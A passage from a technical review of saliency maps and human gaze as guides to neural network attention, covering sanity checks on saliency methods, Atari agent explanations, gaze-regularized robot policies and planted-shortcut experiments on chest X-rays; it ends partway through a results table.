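Gaze would be a poor standard if every expert looked at different things. *Seeing through experts' eyes* compared five radiologists who each read the same 41 chest X-rays. It divided each image into a 4-by-4 grid and added up how long each radiologist looked at each cell. The totals correlated strongly between radiologists, and the four central cells, which contain the lungs and heart, received the most attention. Agreement is easy to reach on a grid this coarse, and a map that just favoured the centre might also have matched the totals well. Agreement about which part of a lung to examine would be more useful to someone training a network.

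There is better evidence that expertise affects gaze in ways the image alone cannot explain. Matsumoto, Terao and colleagues (2011), in *Where Do Neurologists Look When Viewing Brain CT Images?*, showed brain scans of stroke cases to 12 neurologists and 12 controls. The controls often looked at areas that a computer model rated as visually striking, but the neurologists often looked elsewhere. Gaze is also related to accuracy. *New approaches to the analysis of eye movement behaviour across expertise* describes one study in which people who read heart traces correctly looked at them differently from people who misread them, and another that predicted radiologists' errors from their gaze and the texture of the image. It adds that few researchers have studied how similar experts are in the order they look at things (their scan paths).

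### Saliency maps that ignore what the network learned

A saliency map should change if the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output, until the network had lost everything it had learned. After each step, they made a new saliency map and compared it with the original.

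Maps made with plain gradients or Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Maps made with guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, hardly changed. Maps made with guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, also hardly changed.

Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels in the training data and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but their guided backpropagation maps still highlighted parts of the image that would look sensible to a person.

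Integrated gradients is a method that adds up gradients as the image gradually appears from a blank one. After the researchers randomized several blocks of layers, the map still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, were scrambled almost as soon as the randomization began. Gaze maps have no negative values, so anyone comparing an integrated gradients map with gaze is likely to drop the signs and lose much of the information that depends on training.

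The maps that failed the checks looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Such a map could match human gaze because both follow outlines in the picture, regardless of what the network has learned.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied that the result depends on the images. If an image contains one object on a plain background, the maps of a trained and an untrained network may both highlight the object because there is nothing else to highlight. They made images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. The trained network's maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from the untrained network's maps. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. But passing shows only that a map depends on training, and Yona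 and Greenfeld point out that nobody knows what the correct map would be.

### The blurring method on Atari agents

Huber, Limmer and André (2021) ran similar checks on game-playing agents in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. One of the five methods they tested uses the same blurring formula as the Atari study by Guo and colleagues, so their results are directly relevant to that study. They trained an agent on each of four games, including Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, and made saliency maps for 1,000 frames per game.

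When Huber and colleagues randomized the output layer, which most directly affects which action the agent chooses, the blurring maps changed less than they should have. They attribute this to the formula, which adds up changes in the outputs for all the actions, including those the agent did not choose. When they counted only the chosen action, the maps became much more sensitive to the output layer. The saliency maps that Guo and colleagues compared with human gaze may therefore be better at showing what affects the network's output in general than what decided a particular move. Huber and colleagues used a different kind of agent, so the problem may not be equally serious in both studies.

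They also tested whether the pixels a map ranked highest influenced the agent. They started with a frame of solid black or random noise, then restored the original pixels a few at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. If the ranking is right, the agent's output for its original action should recover quickly. They measured the output in two ways in each of the four games. On average, the blurring maps did better than randomly generated maps in all eight comparisons that started from black, but in only three of the eight that started from noise. None of the five methods did well on every version of the test.

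### Testing claims about agents

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers draw conclusions from saliency maps of game-playing agents. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that used the maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. These 11 papers made 46 claims. In all 46, researchers took a salient area to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained what the agent was doing. They tested only three of the claims further. In one test, researchers added a pellet next to a route that their Pac-Man agent had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet, which supported their suspicion that it had memorised the route.

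Some of the claims were impossible to test. One was that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could disprove this. Atrey and colleagues recommend that researchers state their claims more strictly, by naming the salient objects, what the agent has supposedly learned about them and the behaviour that should result.

Atrey and colleagues tested claims in this form by changing the state of the game itself. They used a version of the Atari games that let them set the position of every object, and made saliency maps with three methods: gradients, blurring and masking whole objects. Moving a wall of bricks produces an ordinary frame that the agent might have met, whereas blurring part of a frame produces an image that the game would never show, and a network may respond to it oddly. The change must also preserve the concept being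 tested. A mirror image of a gap in the bricks is still a gap, but moving the player may alter several relevant things at once.

In Breakout, players can dig a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball bounces around behind the wall. Atrey and colleagues began with researchers' well-known claim that agents learn to aim for this tunnel. The tunnel was highly salient in the original frame, and if the agent recognised tunnels, it should have stayed so wherever it was. But it became less salient when they shifted the bricks to the left and more salient when they shifted them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The saliency seemed to depend on the tunnel's location, so the map was poor evidence that the agent had learned what a tunnel is.

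The other two claims concerned Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The score on the screen was often as salient as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used the score to tell where it was on a familiar route. The researchers reset the displayed score to zero from time to time, replaced it with random numbers, fixed it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected how many points the agent earned, usually because it died early. But the score's saliency over time was almost the same as in the normal game. With the method that masks objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27, so the map was little help in predicting which changes would harm the agent.

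Finally, enemies close to the player appeared more salient, as if the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. Measurements over 1,000 frames did not support this. With the object-masking method, the correlation between distance and saliency was weak for all five enemies, and positive for two of them. The blurring method showed a weak tendency for nearer enemies to be more salient, but moving the enemies closer or further away had no consistent effect on saliency with any of the three methods.

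Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but not for explaining it. In Amidar, the map was partly right, because the score did affect how the agent played, but it would have been a mistake to infer from the map how the agent used the score. Comparisons with human gaze can lead to the same mistake. The Breakout test measured only whether the tunnel stayed salient, not whether the agent aimed at it. Another limitation is that all three tests used the same type of agent.

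### Faithfulness and plausibility

A saliency map can convince people without being accurate. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision.

The cloned driver from the earlier example brakes whenever the dashboard light is on. Suppose it sees a frame with a pedestrian ahead and the light on, and its probability of braking is 0.95. Erasing the pedestrian from the image lowers this to 0.94, while erasing the light lowers it to 0.05. A saliency map that highlights the light is therefore faithful, even though it looks wrong to a human driver. An unfaithful map that highlights the pedestrian would look right, and would get a higher attention similarity score when compared with an expert driver's gaze.

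Attention similarity therefore measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should not use human judgements or human-supplied answers to assess faithfulness, because these reflect what people think a model should do. A faithful map has to be accurate even when the model does something else, which is when an overseer needs it most. Huber and colleagues make the same criticism of a study that compared a chess program's saliency maps with the pieces experts considered important.

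An unfaithful map can help people do their job. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. People would soon learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted words, and they would make better decisions, although those words played no part in producing the answers. Better decisions by users are therefore not evidence that a map is faithful.

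Jacovi and Goldberg want to know how faithful an explanation method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. They do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies the model and will sometimes misrepresent it.

### Using maps as hypotheses

Saliency maps remain popular despite these criticisms. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 32 works that use them to explain agents. Perturbation maps are faithful in one respect, since they consist of measured changes in the network's output. But Huber and colleagues show that these measurements depend on how researchers alter the image, so a map made by blurring may not predict what happens when an object moves, disappears or changes colour.

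Supporters also say that a map can suggest a hypothesis to test, and both Guo and colleagues and Atrey and colleagues recommend using maps this way. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) did so in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They made saliency maps by passing the network's output back through its layers and dividing it among the inputs according to their contribution. They then added up the saliency of each object and averaged it over 50 frames, so the result depends less on any one map.

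In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the saliency in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, but about 20% in agents trained with A2C and PPO. This suggests that changing the bricks should harm the DQN and QR-DQN agents more. When Beylier and colleagues changed the bricks' colour, those agents failed almost completely at some points in training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall, which received little saliency, had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

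The researchers also made versions of Pong with a second ball. In one, the agent earned nothing for hitting the second ball, and in another it earned a reward. They then gave trained agents 100 trials in which the agents could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball that had received more saliency, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this. Agents that had never earned anything from the second ball still attended to it and sometimes went for it, which would not have been clear from their scores.

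The main findings in both games held up with three other saliency methods. This is good evidence that saliency maps can predict how an agent will respond to a change, at least when researchers average them over many frames and compare groups of agents. It is weaker support for reading a map of a single frame, as an overseer might want to do just before an agent makes a mistake. Beylier and colleagues say that their profiles cannot establish what an agent uses without tests of its behaviour.

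### Attention weights in language models and robots

The dispute over attention weights began with models that process text. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that very different weights could produce the same prediction, so the weights a model has are not the only possible explanation of its output. Serrano and Smith found that removing the words with the highest weights often made little difference, while removing words with low weights could change the result completely. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), which reviews both studies, concludes that researchers have to remove parts of a model and see what happens. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace that attention could still be one reasonable explanation among several. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes their proposal to test whether a given attention pattern is plausible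 for the model.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, directly increased four small language models' attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation, which other experiments had suggested help a model use earlier text. Attention to them rose by 16–24%. Two models performed no differently, a third got better at some distances and worse at others, and there were early signs that the fourth got worse. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens help through the information stored at their positions, not through the amount of attention they receive. But they confirmed the rise in attention only over short distances, and measured its effects on performance mainly over longer ones.

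Attention weights can still help predict what happens when someone removes a region of an image. A heavily weighted region passes on more information, so removing it should tend to have a larger effect. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) offers this reasoning as an intuition rather than a proof.

*Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares attention weights with a direct test of how image patches influence a robot controller, the vision-language-action policy π0.5. The test blurs a random selection of patches, measures how far the robot's predicted action changes, and adds that change to the blurred patches' totals. After 100 random selections, the patches that most affect the action have the highest totals.

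The researchers compared the two kinds of map by altering the background of the images and checking whether each map changed more when the robot's action changed more. The correlation was 0.64 to 0.78 for their own blurring map, depending on the type of alteration, and 0.49 to 0.64 for attention weights. Attention weights therefore carried much of the same information. The comparison favours the blurring map because its values are themselves changes in the robot's action.

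Zhang, Xu and colleagues then measured how many of the most influential patches lay in irrelevant parts of the scene, such as the wall or unrelated objects. They did this for 41 simulated tasks, 23 of which were new to the robot. The more the robot relied on irrelevant patches, the less often it succeeded, with a correlation of −0.77. This supports the idea behind checking an agent's attention against human judgement, provided the attention map comes from a test of influence. The correlation may be somewhat inflated, since the researchers report the best of five cut-offs for "most influential" and combine familiar tasks with new ones, which the robot would find harder anyway.

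*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) applies a similar test to robots that follow directions. It measures how far the planned path shifts when part of the input is corrupted. These tests need many runs of the network for every frame. π0.5 normally takes 0.079 seconds to choose its actions, but the blurring test takes 5.18 seconds, about 65 times as long. Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore recommend the blurring test for examining recordings, whereas attention weights are available as the robot moves.

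## Is human gaze itself the cause of the gains? Tests on robots

An agent trained on gaze may improve because experts' eye movements carry information that the rest of the recording lacks. It may also improve because the gaze map marks the right object, which an object detector could do too, or because any penalty that narrows the network's attention keeps it off the background. The Atari results didn't settle which explanation is right, since GABRIL only tied with a gaze-free method in the normal games. A cleaner test is to train the same network several times with the same penalty, changing only the map it has to match. Two 2026 studies from the University of Hong Kong did this with robot controllers.

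### Gaze as a target for attention

Both studies trained vision-language-action policies. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, from March, mainly used a policy called π0. *GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), from October, mainly used its successor, π0.5.

The policy divides each camera image into patches, for example a 16-by-16 grid. In the last layer that combines images with language, it compares a summary of the instruction, q, with a description of each patch, kⱼ. This gives attention weights that sum to 1:

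Sⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(q · kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of the vectors. The researchers put gaze on the same grid by turning the gaze positions from a short run of frames into a heat map, adding up the heat in each patch and rescaling, which gives a target Gⱼ. Training then minimises

L = L_action + λ · Σⱼ Gⱼ · ln(Gⱼ / Sⱼ)

L_action is the usual loss for mispredicting the expert's movements. The second term, weighted by λ, is the KL divergence with gaze as the reference.

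If zⱼ is a patch's score before the weights are scaled to sum to 1, the slope of the gaze term with respect to zⱼ is λ(Sⱼ − Gⱼ). Training therefore raises the patch's score when its share of attention, Sⱼ, is below its share of gaze, Gⱼ, and lowers the score when it is above. A patch with 30% of the gaze and 5% of the attention gets an upward push of 0.25λ, which shrinks as the two maps converge.

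The robot needs no gaze data once training ends. It runs on the same inputs as an ordinary policy, so any improvement has to come from what training changed inside the network.

### Predicted gaze in simulation

The March study had no gaze recordings for its robot demonstrations, so a network trained on first-person video of people predicted the gaze maps. Because this network uses frames from before and after the one it is mapping, the target can show where the demonstration is about to go as well as what matters in the current frame.

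On LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks in four suites, the method raised the average success rate over three training runs from 82.0% to 90.8%. The same training raised the success rate of OpenVLA, a policy with a different design, from 68.5% to 74.2%. On a real robot, it raised success rates on three tasks by 8 to 12 percentage points.

The gains were uneven. In the LIBERO-Spatial suite, the robot picks up a bowl from one of ten places and puts it on a plate. Average success rose by 9.6 points, but more than half of the rise came from one place, next to the plate, where success went from 50% to 100%. Gaze made the robot worse at picking up the bowl from a cookie box (100% to 91.3%) and from a drawer (80% to 73.3%).

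The researchers also changed the lighting or added camera noise in three of the suites. Each cell gives the success rate without gaze, then with it:

| Suite | Normal | Changed lighting | Camera noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 85.9% → 95.5% | 77.2% → 89.1% | 82.1% → 91.3% |
| Object | 91.7% → 97.3% | 84.5% → 92.8% | 85.8% → 93.5% |
| Goal | 84.3% → 92.6% | 80.4% → 89.7% | 79.6% → 88.9% |

Gaze training raised success by an average of 7.8 points under normal conditions, 9.8 under changed lighting and 8.7 with camera noise, so the policies trained on gaze lost slightly less when the image got worse. But when one camera view went blank in LIBERO-Spatial, success fell by about 30 points with or without gaze training, and the benefit of gaze shrank from 9.6 points to 8.0. All of these changes degrade the image without moving an object or adding a misleading cue.

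### Recorded gaze on a real robot

For GazeAct, Pani and colleagues recorded the gaze of 20 operators controlling a two-armed robot. Each operator performed 40 tasks 15 times, for a total of 12,000 demonstrations of about 30 seconds each. The operators watched the robot's camera feed on a screen fitted with an eye tracker that took 300 readings a second, so they were looking directly at the images from which the policy learns.

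An operator sees one camera view at a time, switching between a fixed camera above the table and one on each wrist, but the policy receives all three views. The researchers therefore transferred each gaze point to the other views. They used depth measurements to locate the point in space, projected it into the other cameras' images and corrected it by matching nearby visual details. The average error was 1.36 patches across 300 frames checked against hand-marked positions.

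The transfer often failed because something blocked the view or the two images overlapped too little. Averaged over five tasks, it failed for 29% of the targets on the right wrist camera and 21% on the left. In those cases the researchers substituted a map weighted towards the centre. Their "real gaze" data therefore include some of these centre maps, which may have reduced the benefit of using gaze.

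They trained π0.5 with and without the gaze term on the same demonstrations, then ran each version 100 times on each of 18 real tasks, for 1,800 trials per version. The success rate was 48.1% without the gaze term and 58.6% with it. The 95% confidence intervals, 45.8–50.4% and 56.3–60.8%, do not overlap.

With only a hundred trials per task, the intervals with and without gaze overlap on 17 of the 18 tasks. The exception is putting a cup on a plate, where success rose from 39% to 64%. But gaze improved the result on all 18 tasks, by at least 3 points each, which chance variation between trials is very unlikely to explain. The intervals don't cover variation between training runs, so a second run might have given a somewhat larger or smaller gain.

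Gaze also helped in two other tests. On six of the real tasks, it raised OpenVLA's success rate from 45.2% to 55.7%. On LIBERO-Spatial, where people watched the demonstrations instead of controlling the robot, it raised the trained policy's success rate from 57.9% to 69.6%. The policy trained without gaze had reached 85.9% on the same suite in the March study, so the set-ups must differ considerably and the sizes of the two gains are not comparable.

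### Familiar and altered scenes

Half of the 100 trials on each task used the same kind of scene as the demonstrations. In the other half, the researchers moved objects to new places, changed the appearance of nearby things or added unfamiliar distractors.

| | Standard trials | Altered trials | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without gaze | 55.8% | 40.3% | 15.5 points |
| With gaze | 66.8% | 50.3% | 16.5 points |
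| Gain from gaze | 11.0 points | 10.0 points | |

If gaze mainly stopped the policy from relying on irrelevant parts of the scene, it should help more when those parts change. GABRIL found this pattern in Atari, where the gain from gaze roughly doubled in games with a misleading label. In GazeAct, however, gaze improved the robot's performance by about the same amount in altered and unaltered scenes, and altering the scene still lowered its performance by about 16 points.

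In altered scenes, the policy kept 72% of its standard success rate without gaze and 75% with it. This slight improvement is weak evidence of better generalization, though the evidence of better scores is strong.

The researchers report all the alterations together, so a lack of benefit when objects move could hide a real benefit against distractors. The results also varied between tasks. With the cup and plate, gaze added 12 successes in the 50 standard trials and 13 in the 50 altered ones. When the robot had to place an inverted test tube on a stand, gaze added four successes in standard trials and none in altered ones.

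### Gaze compared with other maps

Both studies replaced the gaze map with other targets. The GazeAct comparison covers six of the 18 tasks, and the March comparison covers LIBERO-Spatial.

| Map that attention had to match | GazeAct, six real tasks | March study, LIBERO-Spatial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5% | 85.9% |
| Recorded gaze | 73.5% | not tested |
| Gaze predicted from video | 67.2% | 95.5% |
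| The same predictor, tuned on recorded gaze | not tested | 94.8% |
| Gaze predicted from single images | not tested | 86.3% |
| Centre-weighted map | 55.5% | not tested |
| Uniform map | 49.5% | 57.1% |

The low scores for the uniform map show that spreading attention out is harmful, but not whether concentrating it would help without human gaze. On a grid of 256 patches, a uniform target gives each patch 0.4% of the attention, so the penalty discourages the policy from concentrating on any patch.

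The centre-weighted map is a better test because it does concentrate attention, though often in the wrong place. The robot scored 4 points lower with it than with no map. Concentrating attention is therefore not enough unless the map directs it somewhere useful.

Predicted gaze produced an average gain of 7.7 points, 55% of the 14.0 points from recorded gaze, without any recordings of the operators' eyes. Recorded gaze did better on each of the six tasks, so it seems to contain something useful that the predictor misses. However, recorded gaze helped more on these six tasks than on the other twelve, where its average gain was 8.8 points.

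The March study found no such advantage for recorded gaze. Tuning the predictor on the eye movements of people watching the simulated robot changed the success rate from 95.5% to 94.8%. This may be because viewers can just follow the gripper, whereas an operator has to look at the handle before grasping it. Neither study compared operators' gaze with viewers' gaze on the same task.

Training on maps from DeepGaze, which predicts where people look in a still picture, hardly helped. Maps that resemble human gaze in general were therefore not enough. The useful maps came from a network that was trained on data from people carrying out tasks and whose input included what happened next.

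Neither study tested a map built from object masks, which outline the object the robot should grasp and the place to put it. This is the most important missing comparison, because such a map would focus attention in the right place without using human eye movements. If the robot also succeeded about 73% of the time with this map, gaze would be just one way to label objects. If it succeeded less often, gaze might also help through its timing, or by showing which part of an object to touch, such as the button on a rice cooker.

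Other robot projects already train on targets of this kind. *Premover* (2026) trains a policy to focus on the simulator's outline of the target object until just after the gripper first closes, and then on the outline of the destination. *ReconVLA* (2025) trains a policy to reconstruct the part of the image showing what it is about to manipulate. The researchers call this part the "gaze region", although the task defines it. Zhu and colleagues derived their map from the policy's own errors. Researchers could replace gaze with any of these targets in the GazeAct penalty and rerun the same trials.

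### How closely to copy

The two Hong Kong studies also varied λ, the weight of the gaze term, and got very similar results:

| λ | GazeAct, six real tasks | March study, four LIBERO suites |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no gaze) | 59.5% | 82.0% |
| 0.001 | 73.5% | 90.8% |
| 0.01 | 58.0% | 82.2% |
| 10 | 38.0% | 41.6% |

The weakest pull toward human gaze worked best. Making it ten times stronger removed the benefit, and the strongest pull made both policies perform far worse than they did without gaze. If an expert's attention were the best attention for a robot, matching it more closely should not hurt performance this much.

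In the March study, even the light penalty raised the share of predicted human gaze that fell within the policy's ten most-attended patches from 19% to 51%. Nearly half of the gaze still fell outside those patches, so the best-performing policy's attention was only moderately human-like. Applying the penalty to the average attention of all layers, instead of just the last one, reduced success on LIBERO-Spatial from 95.5% to 87%.

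Human attention may not be the only cause of the damage. If the KL divergence is 2, the gaze term adds 0.002 to the loss when λ is 0.001 and 20 when λ is 10. With a term that large, training mostly optimizes the match to the map and may neglect the movements, so a large λ might fail even with an ideal map. Testing this would require training with a large λ on several different maps, but both studies varied λ only with gaze.

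The tested weights are also far apart, and the best one could lie below 0.001 or between 0.001 and 0.01. A tenfold error is enough to lose the whole gain, so anyone using the method on a new policy would probably have to search for the right weight again.

### Robots that predict a gaze point as they work

Other groups keep using gaze after training. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *GazeVLA*, trained a policy on more than 150 million frames of first-person video, using recorded gaze where it was available. At each step, the policy predicts where a person would look and uses that point as an extra input when choosing its movements. The robot's own demonstrations need no gaze data.

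On six real tasks, the policy's success rate was 12.1 percentage points higher than π0.5's, but unlike π0.5, it had also learned from videos of people doing those tasks. A fairer comparison is with the same policy trained on the same data without the gaze step. On a pick-and-place task, the version without gaze succeeded in 16 of 20 familiar trials and 16 of 30 trials with new positions, objects or backgrounds, compared with 19 and 20 for the version that predicted gaze. These differences are small enough to be chance. Leaving the human video out of the first stage of training had a much larger effect, reducing success to 13 of 20 familiar trials and 3 of 30 new ones. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning from people's behaviour in general.

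Li and colleagues also varied the source of the gaze point in the fruit-collecting task. The robot succeeded in 65% of trials with either its own predicted gaze or a person's live gaze. It succeeded in 50% with points that a vision-language model chose to mark the relevant object, 40% with the gaze input turned off, and 25% with random points.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing gaze with a map of the right object, and gaze did better. The researchers suggest that the model's points located the objects accurately but lacked the timing of human gaze, which moves to the next target before the hand does. However, the comparison was biased towards gaze, because the policy had been trained on gaze points and was given the other kinds only in the test. A policy trained from the start on object points might have used them just as well. Li and colleagues also asked the people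 they recorded for the robot's tasks to concentrate on the relevant objects, so some of the training data is closer to deliberate pointing than to natural gaze.

In *Gaze Prompts* (2026), the robot's software draws a crosshair on the camera image at the predicted gaze point. On a bowl-stacking task, the policy succeeded in 72% of 50 trials with the crosshair and 58% without it. A policy that used gaze only as a training penalty, as in GazeAct, reached 60%. An up-to-date gaze cue during the task may therefore help more than using gaze only in training. But the 14-point difference is only seven trials, and removing a mark the policy was trained with could itself cause failures.

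The same project tested whether attention follows the instruction. The researchers kept the scene fixed, switched the instruction between the red bowl and the yellow one, and measured how much the policy's attention map changed, on a scale where 0 means no change. The change was 0.047 for the ordinary policy, 0.068 with the gaze penalty and 0.117 with the crosshair. Gaze seems to strengthen the link between the words and the part of the image they refer to.

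### Gaze as an instruction

Human gaze clearly adds information when the robot uses it to identify what the user wants. In *Gaze2Act* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026), users wore eye-tracking glasses. A spoken keyword triggers the system to find the object the user is looking at, locate it in the robot's camera view and mark it for the policy. For tasks such as grasping a hammer, the system also marks the part to hold.

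Over 15 tasks with 50 trials each, the robot guided by the user's gaze succeeded 83.5% of the time. A policy that used object masks derived from a written description succeeded 41.5% of the time, and one that used only the description succeeded 23.2% of the time, although the researchers made the descriptions as specific as they could. When the user changed targets halfway through a movement, the gaze-guided robot succeeded in 14 of 30 trials, compared with 5 for the better of two policies that used masks.

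A robot cannot tell from the scene which of several similar cups a person has in mind, so it needs a signal from that person, such as gaze. In GazeAct, by contrast, the instruction already names the object, and gaze is supposed to teach the policy how to find it.

Zuo and colleagues trained their policy without an eye tracker. Annotators marked the target objects and contact points in the demonstrations afterwards, and the policy learned from those marks. It then worked with live gaze, presumably because the system turns gaze into the same kind of mark. For this policy, at least, hand-drawn object masks were an adequate substitute for gaze during training.

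### Sharp vision where the operator looked

Gaze can also determine which part of an image the robot sees in detail. Chuang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Look, Focus, Act*, recorded an operator's gaze through a virtual-reality headset and trained a network to predict it. The robot's vision system then covers the area around the predicted point with small patches and the rest of the image with larger ones. It needs 20 patches instead of 324, which cuts the computation for vision by 94%.

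On six simulated tasks, the better of two versions of this system succeeded in about 74% of trials, compared with 70% for a robot that saw the whole image in fine detail. With distracting objects on the table, the figures were roughly 50% and 45%. A third robot, which also used 20 patches but spread them evenly, succeeded in 66% of trials without distractors and 36% with them. So with the same number of patches, using gaze to place them worked better than spreading them evenly. The researchers did not try aiming the sharp region with anything other than human gaze, and EyeRobot shows that a robot can learn to aim its own.

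On a real robot, the advantage of gaze mostly disappeared. The robot dropped a ball into a hoop in 64% of trials with uniform vision and 62% with gaze. With distractors, it succeeded in 48% with uniform vision and 56% with gaze. When putting a toothbrush into a small hole, it did better with uniform vision, both without distractors (24% to 18%) and with them (18% to 14%). None of these differences is larger than four trials out of 50.

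Li and colleagues later retested the method on the simulated tasks, training one policy for all six instead of one for each. It succeeded in 43% of normal trials, 14% with distractors and none under changed lighting. π0.5, which doesn't use gaze, succeeded in 41%, 22% and 23% under the same conditions. The lighting failure may have little to do with gaze, since Chuang and colleagues had pretrained their vision network on only 60,000 images and warned that it was sensitive to lighting. But the retest also did not reproduce the method's advantage over gaze-free robots in cluttered scenes. The March study also tried sharpening the image around the predicted gaze point and blurring the rest, which lowered success on LIBERO-Spatial from 85.9% to 78.5%. The researchers suspect the blurring removed details the policy needed, such as the shape of the table.

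A University of Tokyo project got much better results with objects in new places, but only partly because of gaze. *Enhancing Reusability of Learned Skills for Robot Manipulation via Gaze and Bottleneck* (Takizawa, Karino and colleagues, 2025) describes GazeBot, a robot that predicts where the operator would look and cuts out a 20-centimetre cube of the three-dimensional scene around that point. It works out where the hand should be just before the delicate part of the task, as an offset from the gaze point. It moves the hand there along a simple curve, then finishes with learned movements.

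The researchers tested GazeBot and several other versions with objects or arms in positions outside the range of the demonstrations. Each figure is the rate of success on the whole task, from 12 trials for the pen and the bottle and 20 for the boxes:

| Policy | Pen into cup | Open bottle | Stack boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GazeBot | 83% | 75% | 75% |
| GazeBot with a flat image crop instead of the 3D cube | 42% | 42% | 40% |
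| GazeBot without the offset from the gaze point | 17% | 42% | 35% |
| ACT, a policy without gaze | 0% | 25% | 15% |
| ACT with the image cropped around gaze | 0% | 8% | 0% |

All but one of these policies used human gaze, yet their success with the pen ranged from 0% to 83%. Simply cropping the image around the gaze point was no better than ignoring gaze, both in this test and with objects in familiar positions. The gains came from using the gaze point as the origin from which the robot measures its movements, much as EyeRobot 2.0 does with a fixation point it learns for itself. An object detector might supply that origin just as well, but Takizawa and colleagues did not test one.

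## Does correcting a model's attention correct its errors? Tests on images

None of the robot studies planted a shortcut and then checked whether gaze training had stopped the robot from using it. This test is much easier with image classifiers, which are networks that assign a label to a picture. Researchers know the right label for every picture, can choose which misleading cues appear with it, and can train the same network many times.

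If correcting a model's attention fails to correct its errors on images, it may fail for agents too, because agents process camera images with the same kinds of network. Successes on images carry over less well, because a classifier's answer doesn't change the next image it sees. These tests therefore leave out the errors that build up when an agent trained to imitate recordings drifts into situations the recordings don't cover. They also leave out the timing of gaze, which may be part of what makes it useful to robots.

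Several of the best-controlled studies use expert-drawn regions or object outlines instead of gaze. These annotations usually mark the evidence more cleanly than gaze does, so where they fail to correct a network's errors, gaze is unlikely to succeed just by marking the right location.

### A planted shortcut

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues used drawn regions in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019 preprint, later presented at the ICLR conference). When a network does badly at a new hospital and its saliency map highlights the patient's shoulder, researchers tend to blame the misplaced attention. If they are right, training the network to ignore everything outside the relevant region should improve both its map and its performance.

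They tried five training methods. GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) penalize saliency outside the region. Masked training shows the network only altered images, in which the pixels outside the region are shuffled. ActDiff uses both versions of each image and minimises

L = L_class + λ · ‖o(x_masked) − o(x)‖₂

Here L_class is the ordinary classification loss, x is the image, x_masked is its shuffled version and o is the network's internal description of an image. The penalty is zero if shuffling the background doesn't change that description. The fifth method, adversarial training, is meant to have a similar effect. A second network is trained to tell the two descriptions apart, and the classifier is trained to prevent it from doing so. In the test, every network is given complete images.

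The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They scored each map by intersection over union (IoU), the area that its brightest part shares with the drawn region, divided by the total area the two cover.

The first experiment used simple pictures containing one or two crosses. In training, a small box sat in one bottom corner when there was one cross and in the other when there were two. In the test images, the corners were swapped. An ordinary network learned to use the box and scored an AUC of 0. Correcting its attention helped, and AUC and IoU rose together across training runs, as the assumption predicts. Masked training was an exception, because the network learned to count crosses while its saliency map still highlighted the box.

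### Real X-rays

Viviano and colleagues then planted shortcuts in two sets of chest X-rays. In the first, the task was to detect an enlarged heart, and one imaging centre supplied 90% of the enlarged hearts in training but 10% in the test. The "region" was the same circle for every image. It left out the edges, where X-rays from the two centres looked different. In the second, the task was to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. Here the regions were boxes around the signs of pneumonia.

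The IoU figures below use integrated gradients, one of three saliency methods in the study. The last two columns come from networks trained and tested without the planted shortcut.

| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, IoU | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, IoU | Heart, AUC, no shortcut | Pneumonia, AUC, no shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
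| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
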